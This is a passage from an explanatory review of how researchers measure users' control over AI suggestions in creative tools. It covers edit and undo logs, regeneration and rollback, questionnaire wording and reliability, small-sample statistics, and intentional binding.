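| Curating, share of edits | 41% | 77% |
| Undoing, share of edits | 45% | 18% |
| Creating, share of edits | 14% | 5% |
| Runs repeated without an edit | 51% | 36% |
| Rated control, out of 7 | 4.5 | 6.2 |

Participants' comments suggest why they edited differently. Nine felt more willing to make changes when they knew that changing one step would not affect the others. One participant tried to rebuild the steps inside the single text box and ended up with long, tangled text, which made them "very nervous to edit anything". In this case more curating probably did reflect more control over execution, because people could predict what an edit would do.

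The percentages should be interpreted carefully because curating covered whatever the other two categories did not, and in the stepwise version it included changes to the model's instructions. The 77% therefore combines control over framing, such as rewording an instruction, with control over execution, such as correcting a sentence in the output. The single text box may also have inflated the figure for undoing, since the model wrote its answer into the same box as the request and people who wanted a fresh attempt had to clear the old one.

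Shares can mislead too. If people undid 45 times in 100 edits with one version and 45 times in 250 edits with the other, the share of undos would fall from 45% to 18% even though their number stayed the same. Because the interface changed both the edits and the ratings, the study does not establish that the people who curated most felt most in control. The figures are now mainly of historical interest, since LaMDA is several generations old and current models can do in one pass much of what it needed separate steps for. The three categories would still suit a layout tool well. When the poster designer makes the date smaller, she is curating, and when she adds a sponsor's logo herself, she is creating.

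### Suggestions that need finishing

Editing also depends on the form of the suggestions. Zhou and Sterman (2024), in *Ai.llude*, had 27 people write short stories in an editor that offered two kinds of suggestion from GPT-3.5 Turbo. One was a fluent continuation of the story. The other was deliberately unfinished and combined four unrelated fragments: a plot turn, a setting detail, a minor background event and a whimsical line. Writers began on their own and could request either kind after 15 minutes or 150 words.

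The study used three measures to compare each suggestion with the passage it became. The first was the percentage of the AI's words that remained. The second was similarity of meaning. To estimate this, the researchers used a language model to turn both versions into lists of numbers, then calculated how closely the lists matched. The third was the number of insertions and deletions the writer made inside the passage.

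| | Fluent | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|
| AI words remaining | 60% | 16% |
| Similarity of meaning (1 = same) | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Insertions and deletions | 444 | 795 |

The same people, working on the same stories with the same model, edited far more when the suggestions were unfinished. Part of the gap comes from the format, because a writer who used one of the four fragments word for word and deleted the rest would keep only about a quarter of the text. Writers also often asked for a fluent continuation when they were stuck and for fragments when they wanted ideas. Even so, the finding makes it risky to compare editing across tools, because a company could double the amount of editing by making its suggestions less usable, without giving users any more control over the result.

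The three measures can also give conflicting results for a single passage. One writer kept most of a suggestion about a diner, changing a few verbs to the past tense, but inserted a long backstory about a pager and a lifelong nemesis in the middle. The number of insertions was therefore very high even though most of the AI's words remained. Other writers took an idea from a suggestion and then deleted all of it, so none of the AI's words remained even though the suggestion had shaped the story.

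Zhou and Sterman hoped that rewriting would strengthen writers' sense that the story was their own, but the evidence for this is thin. The number of edits correlated with ratings of ownership at only about 0.1, as it had in Lee and colleagues' larger dataset. In that dataset, the share of text that people wrote themselves correlated with ownership slightly more strongly, at 0.3. *Interaction-Required Suggestions for Control, Ownership, and Awareness in Human-AI Co-Writing* (2025) explores a related idea, interfaces that require writers to engage with a suggestion before they can use it, but these designs have only been evaluated informally so far.

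### What an edit can mean

The correlations may be weak partly because people edit for different reasons, only some of which go with feeling in charge.

Users can edit AI text to make it their own. The writers Carrera and colleagues interviewed mentioned editing more often than any other way of keeping control over the writing process, and one felt "obviously still in control" after deleting a few of the AI's sentences. *Interaction Techniques that Encourage Longer Prompts Can Improve Psychological Ownership* (2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people felt more ownership when they worked suggestions into a text by hand than when the software inserted them.

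Editing can also mean repairing the AI's text. *PeerPen* (2026) describes a tool that helps people write replies in online mental health communities. Two participants felt they were cleaning up the system's text rather than writing with its help, and one of them would have preferred to write something first and let the AI refine it. Another participant worked in that order and described an even split of the effort and a secure sense of ownership. All three worked on text that combined their own words with the AI's, and a count of edits would not show whether the person or the AI had started it.

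Having to correct the AI's output can even mean that people have less control. *Functional Design of LLM-based Human-AI Interaction* (Lehmann, 2026) describes an experiment in which 18 people wrote on their phones with the early model GPT-2. In one version, the AI kept producing text while the person steered and corrected it. In another, the person picked phrases from a list. The continuous version gave people less control and needed more and longer corrections, because the text kept departing from what they wanted. People who picked phrases did less writing of their own than in any other condition, yet still saw themselves as the authors. Lehmann concludes that the type of action matters more than the number of actions. If the poster tool kept moving the date to places the designer disliked, she would edit constantly, and her modification rate would be high because she was struggling with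 the tool.

Other edits mean very little. Designers nudge elements while they think, try a colour and change it back, or realign something that is already aligned. Logs from mouse-driven tools probably contain more of these edits than logs of typed text, because dragging takes almost no effort and a single drag can pass through dozens of positions.

Leaving a suggestion unedited is just as ambiguous. It can mean that the user checked the suggestion carefully, since programmers in the Copilot study by Mozannar and colleagues were less likely to edit suggestions they had checked before accepting. It can also mean that the suggestion fit well. In *Who Owns the Text?*, Zhang, Bu and Dhillon (2026) gave 176 people AI help with professional writing and randomly chose half of them to receive suggestions in their own style. This half used about five percentage points more of the AI's text and rated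 their ownership 0.43 points higher on a seven-point scale, but the number of edits did not differ significantly. The increase in ownership would therefore not have shown up in the number of edits, and the share of human-written text would have suggested a decrease.

The same experiment also suggests that little editing should not be treated as a good sign either. People made fewer edits with either kind of AI help than when they wrote unaided, and they rated their ownership 0.85 to 1.03 points lower. The comparison is imperfect because the unaided task was an email and the others were a proposal and a cover letter, but the drop in ownership is about twice the gain from matching people's style.

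Users can feel in control for reasons that their edits don't show. Participants in *From Use to Oversight* (2026), who used a version of the CoAuthor editor, felt in control partly because the tool made suggestions only when they asked.

### Data that would separate the readings

Researchers can distinguish many of these cases if they record more than the edit. The table lists evidence that would favour each interpretation of what the poster designer did with a suggestion she had accepted.

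| Reading | Evidence in its favour |
|---|---|
| Authorship | The edit moves the element towards a goal she stated beforehand, or towards the style of elements she made herself |
| Repair | The edit removes a fault that independent designers or an automatic check had already found |
| Idle adjustment | She makes many small changes that almost cancel out, and other designers see no difference between the versions |
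| Satisfaction | She inspected the element, left it alone and can explain why it works |
| Inattention | She never selected or zoomed in on the element, and cannot say afterwards what the tool changed |

Some of this evidence is easy to collect. A log of every position of the date is enough to calculate both the total distance it travelled and the distance between its first and last positions. If the designer dragged it 300 mm in all but left it 2 mm from where it started, she was probably trying out different positions. The final edit distance alone would suggest that she had barely touched it, while the total alone would suggest heavy editing.

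To identify repairs, researchers need a judgement of the suggestion that does not depend on what the designer did with it. They could show independent designers the element before and after the edit, in random order and without saying which version came from the AI, and ask which works better and whether either has a fault. Their answers would show that the 10 mm shift away from the trim line matters, though it is small. Many edits will be both repairs and authorship, as when the designer fixes an illegible date by setting it in a typeface she loves, so the judges should be able to choose both labels.

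Designers' intentions are harder to recover. A tool could ask for a reason after every edit, but the interruptions would change how people work, and many would soon type anything to dismiss the question. Replaying the session afterwards is less intrusive. The researcher can pause at a small random sample of edited and untouched suggestions and ask the designer what she was trying to do. People sometimes invent reasons after the fact, so it helps to have her write down a few goals for the poster before the first suggestion appears. If she wrote "readable from across the street" and later says she enlarged the tool's suggested date for that reason, the written goal supports her explanation.

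## Undo, deletion and dismissal

Undo should be a clearer sign of disagreement than editing because it removes a suggestion altogether instead of changing it, but not every undo is a refusal. The poster designer undid seven of the 14 suggestions she applied, then put three of them back.

Undoing, erasing and aborting an earlier action are all forms of backtracking. Usability researchers studied backtracking in design software well before generative AI, and their findings help explain what researchers can infer from an undo.

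### Backtracking as a sign of trouble

Usability testers can find where people have difficulty with software by watching participants one at a time, but this is expensive. *Backtracking Events as Indicators of Usability Problems in Creation-Oriented Applications* (Akers, Jeffries and colleagues, 2012) proposes backtracking analysis, which uses logs of undo and erase events to find these difficulties. Several people work side by side on separate computers for 15 to 20 minutes. The software logs the time of every undo and erase, and a recorder captures each screen. A program then cuts a video clip of about 20 seconds around each event, merging clips that overlap. Afterwards, the participants watch their clips in pairs. One explains what led her to backtrack, whether the software surprised her and how she got around the problem. The other asks questions until the answers are clear, and then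 they swap roles.

The explanations were essential. When the researchers showed clips without commentary to two of SketchUp's interface designers, nearly half the clips seemed to contain a problem that the designers could not identify. Asking people to think aloud while they worked helped little because they often forgot. People who commented on their clips alone gave abrupt answers. Having a partner greatly improved the commentary, even though the partners rarely asked anything.

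The team first tested the idea in *Undo and Erase Events as Indicators of Usability Problems* (2009), with 35 people who built a small bridge or a bedroom in the 3D modelling program Google SketchUp. Participants could also press a button to report a problem. In a later experiment, 24 people retouched photographs in Adobe Photoshop. In the table, a false alarm is any clip in which the researcher found no usability problem.

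| Program and event | Clips analysed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| SketchUp, undo | 129 | 0 |
| SketchUp, erase | 103 | 63 (61%) |
| SketchUp, undo and erase combined | 232 | 63 (27%) |
| SketchUp, self-report | 92 | 1 (1%) |
| Photoshop, undo | 102 | 5 (4.9%) |
| Photoshop, self-report | 96 | 3 (3.1%) |

Deletion was therefore much weaker evidence of trouble than undo. Some people erased surplus edges that SketchUp draws as a by-product of normal modelling, and others erased temporary lines they had drawn to align objects. Among the Photoshop false alarms, two came from people trying out features to learn what they did, and one came from a person who cleared a selection to see the image better and then used undo to restore it.

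Backtracking also revealed about as many severe problems as self-report did (23 against 22 in SketchUp, and 14 each in Photoshop), including some that nobody had reported. In 30 of the 52 answers SketchUp users gave for not reporting a problem, they said they had blamed themselves rather than the software.

None of the 129 undo clips was a false alarm, but the study's design helped produce this result. The researchers counted any difficulty visible in a clip, even one unrelated to the undo, and these incidental problems made up nearly 20% of the SketchUp total. They also deliberately gave people exact goals, such as a doorway 6 feet 3 inches high, because with freer goals many undos might have meant only that the person had changed their mind.

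Akers and colleagues recommend the method for tasks with clear goals, because people may otherwise backtrack to explore alternatives. They also advise against using it with programs that make undo rare. Adobe Lightroom, for example, keeps each adjustment's settings visible, so people can change a setting later instead of undoing the adjustment. Much design work with AI has open goals, and some AI tools also keep their settings adjustable, so we can't assume that 95% or more of undos in such a tool indicate trouble.

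### Undo as a way of seeing

*EchoLadder*, the study of AI suggestions for furnishing virtual rooms, shows that the meaning of undo can change when the goal is open-ended. Clicking an applied suggestion undoes all its changes and leaves the other suggestions in place. Nine of the 12 participants used undo to correct results that didn't match what they wanted.

Six participants also used undo to find out what a suggestion had done. A headset shows only part of the room at a time, so the AI might change something out of view. Other changes were in view but too slight to notice. Participants could apply the suggestion, undo it and apply it again, making the change appear and disappear until they spotted it. In the comparison version, which had no list of suggestions, one participant found it hard to keep track of changes.

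The tool had not made its changes visible enough, which is a usability problem. The undos indicate this poor transparency, as well as a sensible use of control over execution. Counting them as rejections would be wrong, because each sequence ended with the suggestion applied.

### Five meanings of an undo

The following table lists five reasons for undoing a suggestion, including rejection and comparison, and the pattern each would typically leave in the poster tool's log.

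| Meaning | Typical pattern |
|---|---|
| Rejection | She applies the suggestion, has time to look at it, undoes it and never applies it again |
| Comparison | She applies, undoes and reapplies the same suggestion within seconds, making no other changes |
| Slip | She applies and undoes the suggestion almost at once, then clicks on the one next to it |
| Exploration | She applies and undoes several alternatives for the same element, then keeps one or none |
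| Late regret | She undoes the suggestion long after applying it, with many other changes in between |

These patterns are plausible starting points for coding a log, but they overlap. A designer who undoes a suggestion after one second may have clicked on it by mistake or disliked it immediately. If she switches a suggestion on and off three times and leaves it off, she has compared the design with and without it and then rejected it.

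Users may press undo even when nothing has changed. One SketchUp user tried to move an anchored object. Nothing happened, but he pressed undo to make sure he hadn't changed anything. Software can detect this case by comparing the design before and after the undo.

For the ambiguous cases, researchers could adapt the method of Akers and colleagues by cutting clips around a random sample of undos and having designers explain each undo to a partner. The original questions covered surprise and workarounds, but researchers studying AI suggestions should also ask whether the designer wanted to remove the suggestion or to see the difference it made. Comparing the answers with the codes would show how often the patterns in the table are wrong.

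### Rates and times

The raw undo rate is the share of applied suggestions that the person undid at least once. The net reversal rate leaves out those that the person applied again. For the poster designer, the two rates are:

raw undo rate = 7/14 = 50%

net reversal rate = 4/14 = 29%

The two rates differ because she undid and then reapplied three suggestions. Reporting only the raw rate would suggest that she rejected half of what she tried. Dividing the log's 7 "undo" entries by its 17 "apply" entries gives 41%, which is harder to interpret because every comparison adds to both counts.

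The net reversal rate depends on the software linking each undo to a particular suggestion. Suppose one of the four suggestions the designer removed had added a decorative star, and she had removed the star with the delete key instead of undo. A simple log would then contain three net reversals and one suggestion that she kept but edited very heavily. Researchers should count such deletions as reversals, but first check whether the element had been useful as a temporary guide, like the construction lines in SketchUp.

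Time to undo is the interval between applying a suggestion and undoing it. Suppose the four suggestions that the designer removed for good lasted 2 seconds, 8 seconds, 30 seconds and 20 minutes. The mean is just over five minutes, which is not close to any of the four times, and the median of 19 seconds obscures the 20-minute undo. With so few undos, it is better to list each time individually. The cut-off also affects the undo rate. If researchers checked each suggestion ten minutes after the designer applied it, they would miss the last undo and report a rate of 3/14, or 21%.

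Designers also have less time to undo suggestions that they apply near the end of a session. If a designer accepts a new typeface one minute before sending the poster to the printer, the log covers only one minute in which they could have undone it. A fairer measure is the share of suggestions undone within a fixed period, such as five minutes, counting only those applied at least that long before the session ends.

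### When people do not press undo

A designer who never undoes a suggestion may be satisfied with all of them, or she may not have noticed what they changed, which six EchoLadder users were guarding against. She may also have corrected unwanted changes without using undo. In EchoLadder's comparison version, people frequently deleted misplaced objects, and a designer with a chat box can type "put it back".

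Adjustable settings also reduce the need for undo. In the image editor Atelier, the AI builds small panels of controls that stay available after the first change. Amin and colleagues found that participants changed settings 26.15 times a minute with these panels and 10.98 times without them. Someone who raises the contrast and then drags the slider back has reversed the change, but the log records two edits and no undo.

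Users can also reject an AI proposal before it changes the design. Atelier's users accepted an average of 2.00 proposals per session and dismissed 2.58, so counting only undos would have missed much of what they turned down. Dismissals are also ambiguous, because the number of panels a participant had open at once peaked at 6.58 on average, and some participants may have closed a panel to clear space rather than because they disliked it.

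*ECHO* (Fu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) studied a slide editor in which the AI lists its planned changes and waits for the user to confirm them. Fourteen people used it to turn rough slides into a polished academic presentation. On average, they gave 11.4 instructions and used undo 1.7 times per task, and they confirmed 81.3% of the AI's plans. If each instruction produced one plan, they rejected about two plans per task before anything changed, slightly more than the number of undos. This estimate is rough, partly because the paper also reports a 24.1% rejection rate for academic tasks, which doesn't match the confirmation rate.

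People used undo in ECHO mostly after the AI had moved something and the result differed slightly from what they had pictured. This is closer to SketchUp, where undo was a sign of trouble, than to EchoLadder, where people used it to make comparisons. One reason may be that ECHO's participants had a target presentation, whereas EchoLadder's users were inventing a room.

Fear can also keep the number of undos low. Before building ECHO, Fu and colleagues interviewed ten people who often make presentations. Four were afraid that AI would do irreversible damage to finished slides, and three described edits that had corrupted a diagram, an animation or a linked chart, which they had to rebuild from scratch. As a result, people used AI for drafts and avoided it on nearly finished work, so a log of their finished slides would contain no AI suggestions to undo. All ten participants said that a reliable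 undo would make them more willing to use AI at that stage.

### What one undo removes

Undo counts also depend on how much the software reverses at a time. With single-step undo, a person has to reverse the most recent change first. Selective undo can remove an earlier change and leave later ones in place. Whole-session undo returns the file to its state at the start of the session.

Suppose a designer applies six suggestions and regrets only the first. The table shows what the log would contain, assuming she presses undo and then restores the other five if she has lost them.

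| Type of undo | "Undo" entries | Suggestions undone at least once | Net reversals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-step | 6 | 6 | 1 |
| Selective | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Whole-session | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Her opinion of the suggestions is the same in every row, but the raw undo rate is 100% for single-step and whole-session undo and 17% for selective undo. Net reversals are more comparable, as long as she can get the other five suggestions back. If the tool no longer offers them, all six will look like rejections. She may also decide that removing the first suggestion isn't worth the trouble, in which case the log will show neither an undo nor her regret.

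A log can record a selective undo that changed nothing in the design. *Baseline* (2025), which describes a system for tracking changes to data, explains why software can't simply delete an old action from the history when other people share the file. The system works out the action's inverse, then determines what that inverse should change in the current version, given everything that has happened since. If someone has already overwritten the same item, the undo should have no effect. In the poster tool, if the AI enlarged the date and the designer then set her own size, undoing the AI's suggestion would add an undo to the log but leave her size in place.

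ECHO saves a snapshot of the file before each set of AI changes, so a single undo can reverse hundreds of them. Fu and colleagues tested it on 11 real presentations, applying up to several hundred operations to each and then undoing them all at once. Every file returned to its original state, byte for byte. This is good evidence of actual control because it checks that undo works, though it doesn't measure how often people want to undo.

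Some tools also limit how far back people can undo. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) describes OpenDev, a programming agent whose basic undo command keeps the last 50 file operations. The paper reports that users rarely need to undo anything older than the last dozen or so, but gives no figures. Even if that is true of programming, a designer may only notice a clumsy colour scheme when the whole poster is finished. OpenDev also keeps a separate snapshot of each step, so it can restore more than the undo command can.

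### Regeneration and rollback

Many generative tools have a button for regenerating a result, and pressing it can mean something different from undo. In EchoLadder, regenerating a suggestion keeps its wording and produces a new way of carrying it out, so someone who regenerates "add a neutral-coloured sofa" probably still wants a sofa. Logging regeneration separately from undo can therefore help researchers tell whether users disliked the result or the idea.

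People seem to choose between regeneration and repair according to the size of the problem. Users of the sketch-animation tool tested by Trinh and colleagues intervened in only five of its proposals. They repaired two by hand and sent three back to the AI, then repaired two of those three by hand. In interviews, they said they repaired small faults themselves, such as a few lines assigned to the wrong object. They said they regenerated when a whole movement was wrong, such as one in the wrong direction, because the correction was easier to describe than to draw.

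They also made repairs by hand to avoid losing the parts they liked. Regeneration often replaces good work along with bad, so it gives users less precise control than it appears to. One of Fu and colleagues' interviewees asked an AI tool to move a chart up and shrink a title. Each new attempt redid the whole slide, and after the sixth prompt the interviewee gave up and dragged the chart by hand. In *GenTune* (2025), a study of AI image tools for environment design, participants made broad changes by prompt first and retouched selected areas afterwards, so that a new image would not overwrite their detailed work. A low regeneration rate late in a project may therefore reflect caution rather than satisfaction with the results.

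*Compos3D* (2026) compared regeneration with "remixing", which lets people bring back features that regeneration has lost. Its eight participants gave remixing an average control rating of 6.12 and regeneration 4.12. The sample is tiny and remixing was the study's own technique, but the participants gave a convincing reason for feeling less control with regeneration, which was that it sometimes removed features they wanted to keep.

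Rollback returns a project to an earlier version, often called a checkpoint, and some people use it routinely. A participant in *Vibe Coding in Product Teams* (2025), which studied people who build software by instructing AI, recommended generating a little code at a time and returning to the previous step if it failed. Someone who follows this advice will have a high rollback rate because they are working carefully. *Towards Effective Generation of Interactive Visualizations with Vibe Coding* (2026) found current tools lacking in visual version control, and recommended rollback, previews of the differences between versions, and locks that stop the AI from changing chosen parts.

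Designers may reuse work that they earlier undid or set aside. *HistoryPalette* (2025) presents an image editor that stores earlier alternatives so that people can reuse them. If a designer abandons one version of a photograph but later borrows its sky, it would be wrong to record the abandonment as a final rejection. Researchers could avoid this mistake by tracking whether any part of an abandoned version reappears in the finished work.

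Rollback can even let people change how an agent approaches a task. *From Watching to Steering* (2026) describes VibeTrace, a tool that displays a coding agent's work as a branching trace. In one participant's project, the agent had built an application without asking about its visual style. The participant returned to the point just before development began, started a new branch and told the agent to settle the design first. The agent then asked questions about it, whereas an ordinary undo would only have removed the result. The original attempt remained visible in grey, so the participant could compare the two.

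### Control exercised or control lacking?

Frequent undo can be seen as a sign that the designer is in charge, trying suggestions freely and removing those she dislikes, or that the tool keeps doing things she doesn't want. Both interpretations have some support.

EchoLadder's users favoured the first. One said that undo and regeneration let them try suggestions one by one and stop when they didn't like the results, and another said that being selective let them cut their losses partway through. These comments show that people value having undo available, but *EchoLadder* does not report whether people who undo more have more control.

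The work on SketchUp and Photoshop supports the second interpretation, since almost every undo clip contained some difficulty. So does the AI Chains experiment, in which undoing made up a smaller share of edits in the version that people rated higher for control. But an undo can also be evidence of strong control after a suggestion takes effect. Needing to undo a change suggests that the person could not predict or prevent it, but a successful undo shows that they could reverse it.

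The undo rate cannot separate the quality of the suggestions from how well the designer spots poor ones. Suppose two designers each apply 20 suggestions and permanently undo four, all of them poor. Both have a net reversal rate of 20%. Eight of the first designer's 20 suggestions were poor, so she caught half of them and left four in her poster. Only four of the second designer's were poor, and she caught them all.

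The number of times a person uses undo is better treated as a clue about the tool than as a measure of the person's control. Whether undo works, how much other work it removes and how far back it reaches are more direct evidence of control over execution. What happens after each undo also matters. If a designer undoes a suggestion, changes her request and soon gets a result she keeps, she has steered the tool. If she undoes six versions in a row and then moves the date on a poster by hand, she still decides what goes on the poster, but she has had very little control over the AI.

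## Ratings of control

Users' ratings of control depend partly on how researchers word the question, and the wording varies a lot between studies. A designer who undoes six versions of an AI suggestion and then moves the date on a poster by hand might give the tool a low rating because the AI kept getting it wrong, or a high one because she made the final decision.

### One item and its descendants

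The AI Chains experiment compared a single text box with a task split into visible steps. Wu and colleagues measured control with one item, labelled "Controllable", which combined the statements "I felt I had control creating with the [...] system" and "I can steer the system towards the task goal." Participants gave both statements a single rating from 1 to 7.

Survey researchers call this a double-barrelled item, and someone who agrees with only one half has no right way to answer it. The poster designer may feel in control because nothing changes without her consent, but be unable to get the tool to produce what she wants. Because the item also mentions the task goal, some of the higher control rating for the version with visible steps may reflect better results, since independent judges usually preferred the work people made with it. Participants also rated the versions after using both,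 which encourages people to exaggerate the contrast.

*Proxona* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2025) adapted the item for a system that turns the comments on a YouTube channel into simulated viewers, whom the channel's owner can question about a planned video. Participants rated a statement that they had "enough control", which continued with "in other words" and a sentence about steering. This wording defines control as steering. The word "enough" also changes the question, since a person can have very little control and still have enough for the job. The study was in Korean, so translation may have altered the meaning further.

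The 11 participants gave Proxona an average of 5.18 out of 7 for control, the lowest of the five items that Choi and colleagues adapted from AI Chains. Ratings also varied more for control than for the other four items. Because the sample is so small, the 95% confidence interval (the range of true averages that fit the data reasonably well) is wide, from about 4.1 to 6.3. It includes both of the AI Chains averages, 4.5 for the text box and 6.2 for the visible steps. Participants did not rate control for their usual way of working, so there is no baseline for comparing the 5.18.

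Other questionnaires keep the label "controllable" but use different statements. *Reflexa* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant for artists who write code to make visual or interactive work, and measured control with two statements. *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP*, which studied a tool for planning school projects, used three.

| Study | Statement | What it is about |
|---|---|---|
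| Wu and colleagues | Felt in control, and could steer the system towards the goal | A general feeling, and steering |
| Choi and colleagues | Had enough control, and could steer the system | Sufficient control, and steering |
| Wang and colleagues | "I can control AI to generate responses in line with my expectations" | Steering |
| Wang and colleagues | "I know how to modify my operations to correct AI's responses" | Correcting |
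| *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* | Can adjust the AI's behaviour at any time to suit one's intentions | Steering and correcting |
| *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* | "The tool provides clear options for me to guide its output" | What the interface offers |
| *Thinking in Graphs with CoMAP* | In control of the final outcome, rather than the AI | Having the final say |

The poster designer could agree that she can steer the tool, that she can correct it, or that she has the final say, and reject the other two. If the tool enlarges the date whenever she asks it to make the date easier to find, she can steer it. If it also breaks the headline each time and she can't work out how to prevent that, she can't correct it. She has the final say in either case because she decides what goes to the printer. So does a designer who hates the tool and does everything by hand, and she could truthfully give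 the last item in the table a 7.

None of the seven statements clearly covers control over framing. If a tool proposed only changes to type size, a designer could agree with all seven without noticing that it had never prompted her to consider the choice of photograph. Her ratings would still be accurate about her control over execution.

### Adding items together

Using several items reduces the effect of chance. If someone misreads a statement or hesitates between 5 and 6, the slip matters less in a total of three answers than in a single one. But a total only makes sense if the items belong together. The usual check is Cronbach's alpha:

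α = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − Σ*v* / *V*)

Here *k* is the number of items, Σ*v* is the sum of the items' variances, and *V* is the variance of people's total scores. Variance measures how much scores differ from person to person. If the items are unrelated, *V* equals Σ*v* and alpha is 0. If people who score high on one item tend to score high on the others, *V* exceeds Σ*v* and alpha moves towards 1. For example, if three items each have a variance of 2 and the totals have a variance of 12, alpha is 1.5 × (1 − 6/12) = 0.75, slightly above the conventional threshold of 0.7.

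For two items with equal variances, alpha depends only on the correlation *r* between them:

α = 2*r* / (1 + *r*)

In their study of social media feeds, Hsu and colleagues combined two control items. The items correlated at 0.36, which implies an alpha of about 0.53. Ten items with the same average correlation would reach 0.85. A long questionnaire can therefore look reliable even when its items are only loosely related.

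Alpha also doesn't show what the items measure. Three items meant to measure control would produce a high alpha even if they all reflected how much people liked the tool. A low alpha may only mean that the items cover different kinds of control. For example, two designers could both total 15 on the three CoMAP items, one by giving 7 for adjusting the AI, 6 for the options and 2 for the final outcome, and the other by giving 3, 5 and 7. The first finds the AI easy to direct but feels little control over the final poster, while the second finds the AI hard to direct but feels that she decided what to print. Reporting the items separately would preserve this difference.

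Alpha needs at least two items, so researchers can't calculate it for the single AI Chains item. They could instead ask the same people again after a second session and see how closely the answers agree, although practice may have changed how much control people really had.

Totals can also be hard to interpret when the length of the scale is unclear. Wang and colleagues report an average control score of 14.2 for Reflexa and 12.3 for the comparison version. Two seven-point items can total at most 14, so the scale must have been longer. Their appendix describes a separate question about reliance on AI as seven-point, but the average answer for Reflexa was 8.28.

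### What a dozen people can show

Small samples make control ratings imprecise even when the questions are well worded. Suppose 12 designers each use two versions of the poster tool and rate the version with AI suggestions 0.8 points higher for control on average. If the differences between each designer's two ratings have a standard deviation, or typical spread, of 1.5 points, the 95% confidence interval for the average difference runs from −0.15 to 1.75. The ratings are then compatible with anything from a slight loss of control to a gain of nearly two points.

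If the true difference is moderate, at half a standard deviation (0.75 points in this example), a study of 12 people has only about a 35% chance of producing a statistically significant result. An 80% chance would require 34 people. The non-significant difference in control ratings among EchoLadder's 12 participants is therefore weak evidence either way about whether control improved.

Significant results from small studies tend to be exaggerated. With 12 designers and the same spread of answers, an average difference must be at least about 0.95 points to count as significant. If the true difference were 0.45 points, any study that detected it would report at least double that. Readers who see only published successes will overestimate how much a typical tool improves control.

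The 18 participants in the Reflexa study rated their control 1.9 points higher with Reflexa on the combined score, a significant difference. The confidence interval, calculated from the reported test statistic, runs from about half a point to a little over three points. Reflexa probably made people feel more in control, but the study doesn't show whether the gain was trivial or large.

People often want to please researchers and can usually guess which version the researchers built. Dell and colleagues (2012), in *"Yours is Better!"*, showed people in Bangalore two identical video players and found that participants were about two and a half times as likely to prefer the one they believed the interviewer had developed. Control ratings are probably open to the same bias, and a larger sample would not remove it.

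### Can people tell control from ownership?

Wang and Pushkarna collected unusually detailed data on whether people separate control from related feelings. Their system, the Proactive Co-Creator (PaCC), asks clarifying questions and displays an editable diagram of its assumptions before it generates an image, story or video. Eight colleagues tried it for 30 minutes, then rated its effect on their sense of agency, control, ownership and authorship. For each of these feelings, they gave up to 20 ratings, because they rated the whole system and four of its features separately for their ideas, style, process and final result.

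When Wang and Pushkarna averaged each person's ratings, the correlations between the four qualities ranged from 0.80 to 0.95. The highest was between agency and control. People who felt that PaCC had increased their agency almost always felt that it had increased their control.

Eight people are too few to establish that the four ratings reflect one general feeling, as the correlations might suggest. Only seven rated authorship, and a correlation of 0.80 among seven people has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.97, so the true relationship could be anything from very weak to nearly perfect. The correlation of 0.95 between agency and control is more precisely estimated, with an interval of about 0.74 to 0.99.

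The correlations are lower when calculated from individual ratings, ranging from 0.60 (agency and ownership) to 0.83 (agency and control). Averaging removes much of the random variation in single answers but keeps the effect of people's general habits, such as rating everything highly. The individual ratings form up to 160 pairs, but they all come from the same eight people.

The questionnaire probably also made the ratings more similar. Participants filled in four grids with identical rows consecutively, and Wang and Pushkarna had told them beforehand that the study concerned their sense of agency. Some of the similarity comes from overlap in what the terms mean. When asked to define "sense of agency", six of the eight participants mentioned control over the process and three mentioned ownership.

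Yet participants did distinguish authorship from control. Of the six people who rated both for their work with PaCC, five put authorship 0.75 to 1.25 points lower on the five-point scale. A correlation does not show this difference, because it measures only whether two ratings rise and fall together. One participant said that agency, ownership and control seemed similar, but that authorship hardly changed, because they were "still the author regardless".

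Four participants reported a strong sense of ownership and four a weak one, for reasons that had little to do with whether the controls worked. One had started without an idea of her own. Another had philosophical objections to the way companies train AI on artists' work. A third said that PaCC had offered options at every step, and that by the end he no longer knew whether the result was what he had originally wanted. His complaint was about control over framing, but it appeared in this questionnaire as low ownership.

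Researchers could test whether people distinguish control from ownership by changing something that should affect only one of them. A more reliable undo button should raise a poster designer's control rating without increasing her sense that the concept is hers. Letting her start from her own sketch should raise her ownership rating more than her control rating. If both ratings rose equally in both cases, she would probably be reporting a general impression of the tool.

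### Better-tested instruments

Psychologists have developed more thoroughly tested questionnaires, but most were designed for other purposes. The Sense of Agency Scale, which Tapal and colleagues published in 2017, has 13 statements, such as "I am in full control of what I do". Some describe feeling in charge of one's actions, and others describe feeling like an instrument of outside forces. The scale measures people's general beliefs about themselves, which should not change when a designer switches layout tools. It would be more useful for describing participants, for example to check whether those who generally feel in control rate every tool highly.

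Polito and colleagues created the Sense of Agency Rating Scale to measure how hypnosis disrupts people's feeling of acting voluntarily. Respondents rate how involuntary and how effortless an action felt. Effortlessness under hypnosis suggests weakened agency, but in a layout tool it may only mean that the buttons are well placed.

The Creativity Support Index is the closest of these to design work. Cherry and Latulipe developed it to assess how well a tool supports creative tasks, using two statements for each of six factors: collaboration, enjoyment, exploration, expressiveness, immersion and whether the results were worth the effort. People also compare the factors in pairs to show how much each matters for the task, and these choices weight the final score out of 100. None of the factors is control, so a tool that delighted people could score very well even if it made most of their decisions.

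Studies also vary in how they apply the index. Wang and colleagues report totals of 94.7 for Reflexa and 74.8 for the comparison version. These totals are unweighted sums of the six factor scores, so the maximum is 120 if each factor has the usual 20 points. Reading 94.7 as a score out of 100 would therefore overstate Reflexa's result.

Lawton and colleagues extended the index in 2023 for mixed-initiative systems, in which the person and the AI can both contribute. Their version adds questions about the interaction, including communication with the system, alignment with the person's goals, and whether the system feels more like a tool or a partner. These questions suit AI suggestions much better, but the answers are still self-reports, and researchers have had only a few years to test the questions.

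### Measuring agency by timing

Intentional binding is meant to measure the sense of agency without asking people about it. In the original experiment, published by Haggard and colleagues in 2002, people watched a fast clock hand and pressed a key whenever they liked. A tone followed 250 milliseconds later. On some trials people reported where the hand was when they pressed the key, and on others where it was when they heard the tone. Compared with trials with only the key press or only the tone, they placed the press about 15 milliseconds later and the tone about 46 milliseconds earlier, so the two seemed only about 189 milliseconds apart.

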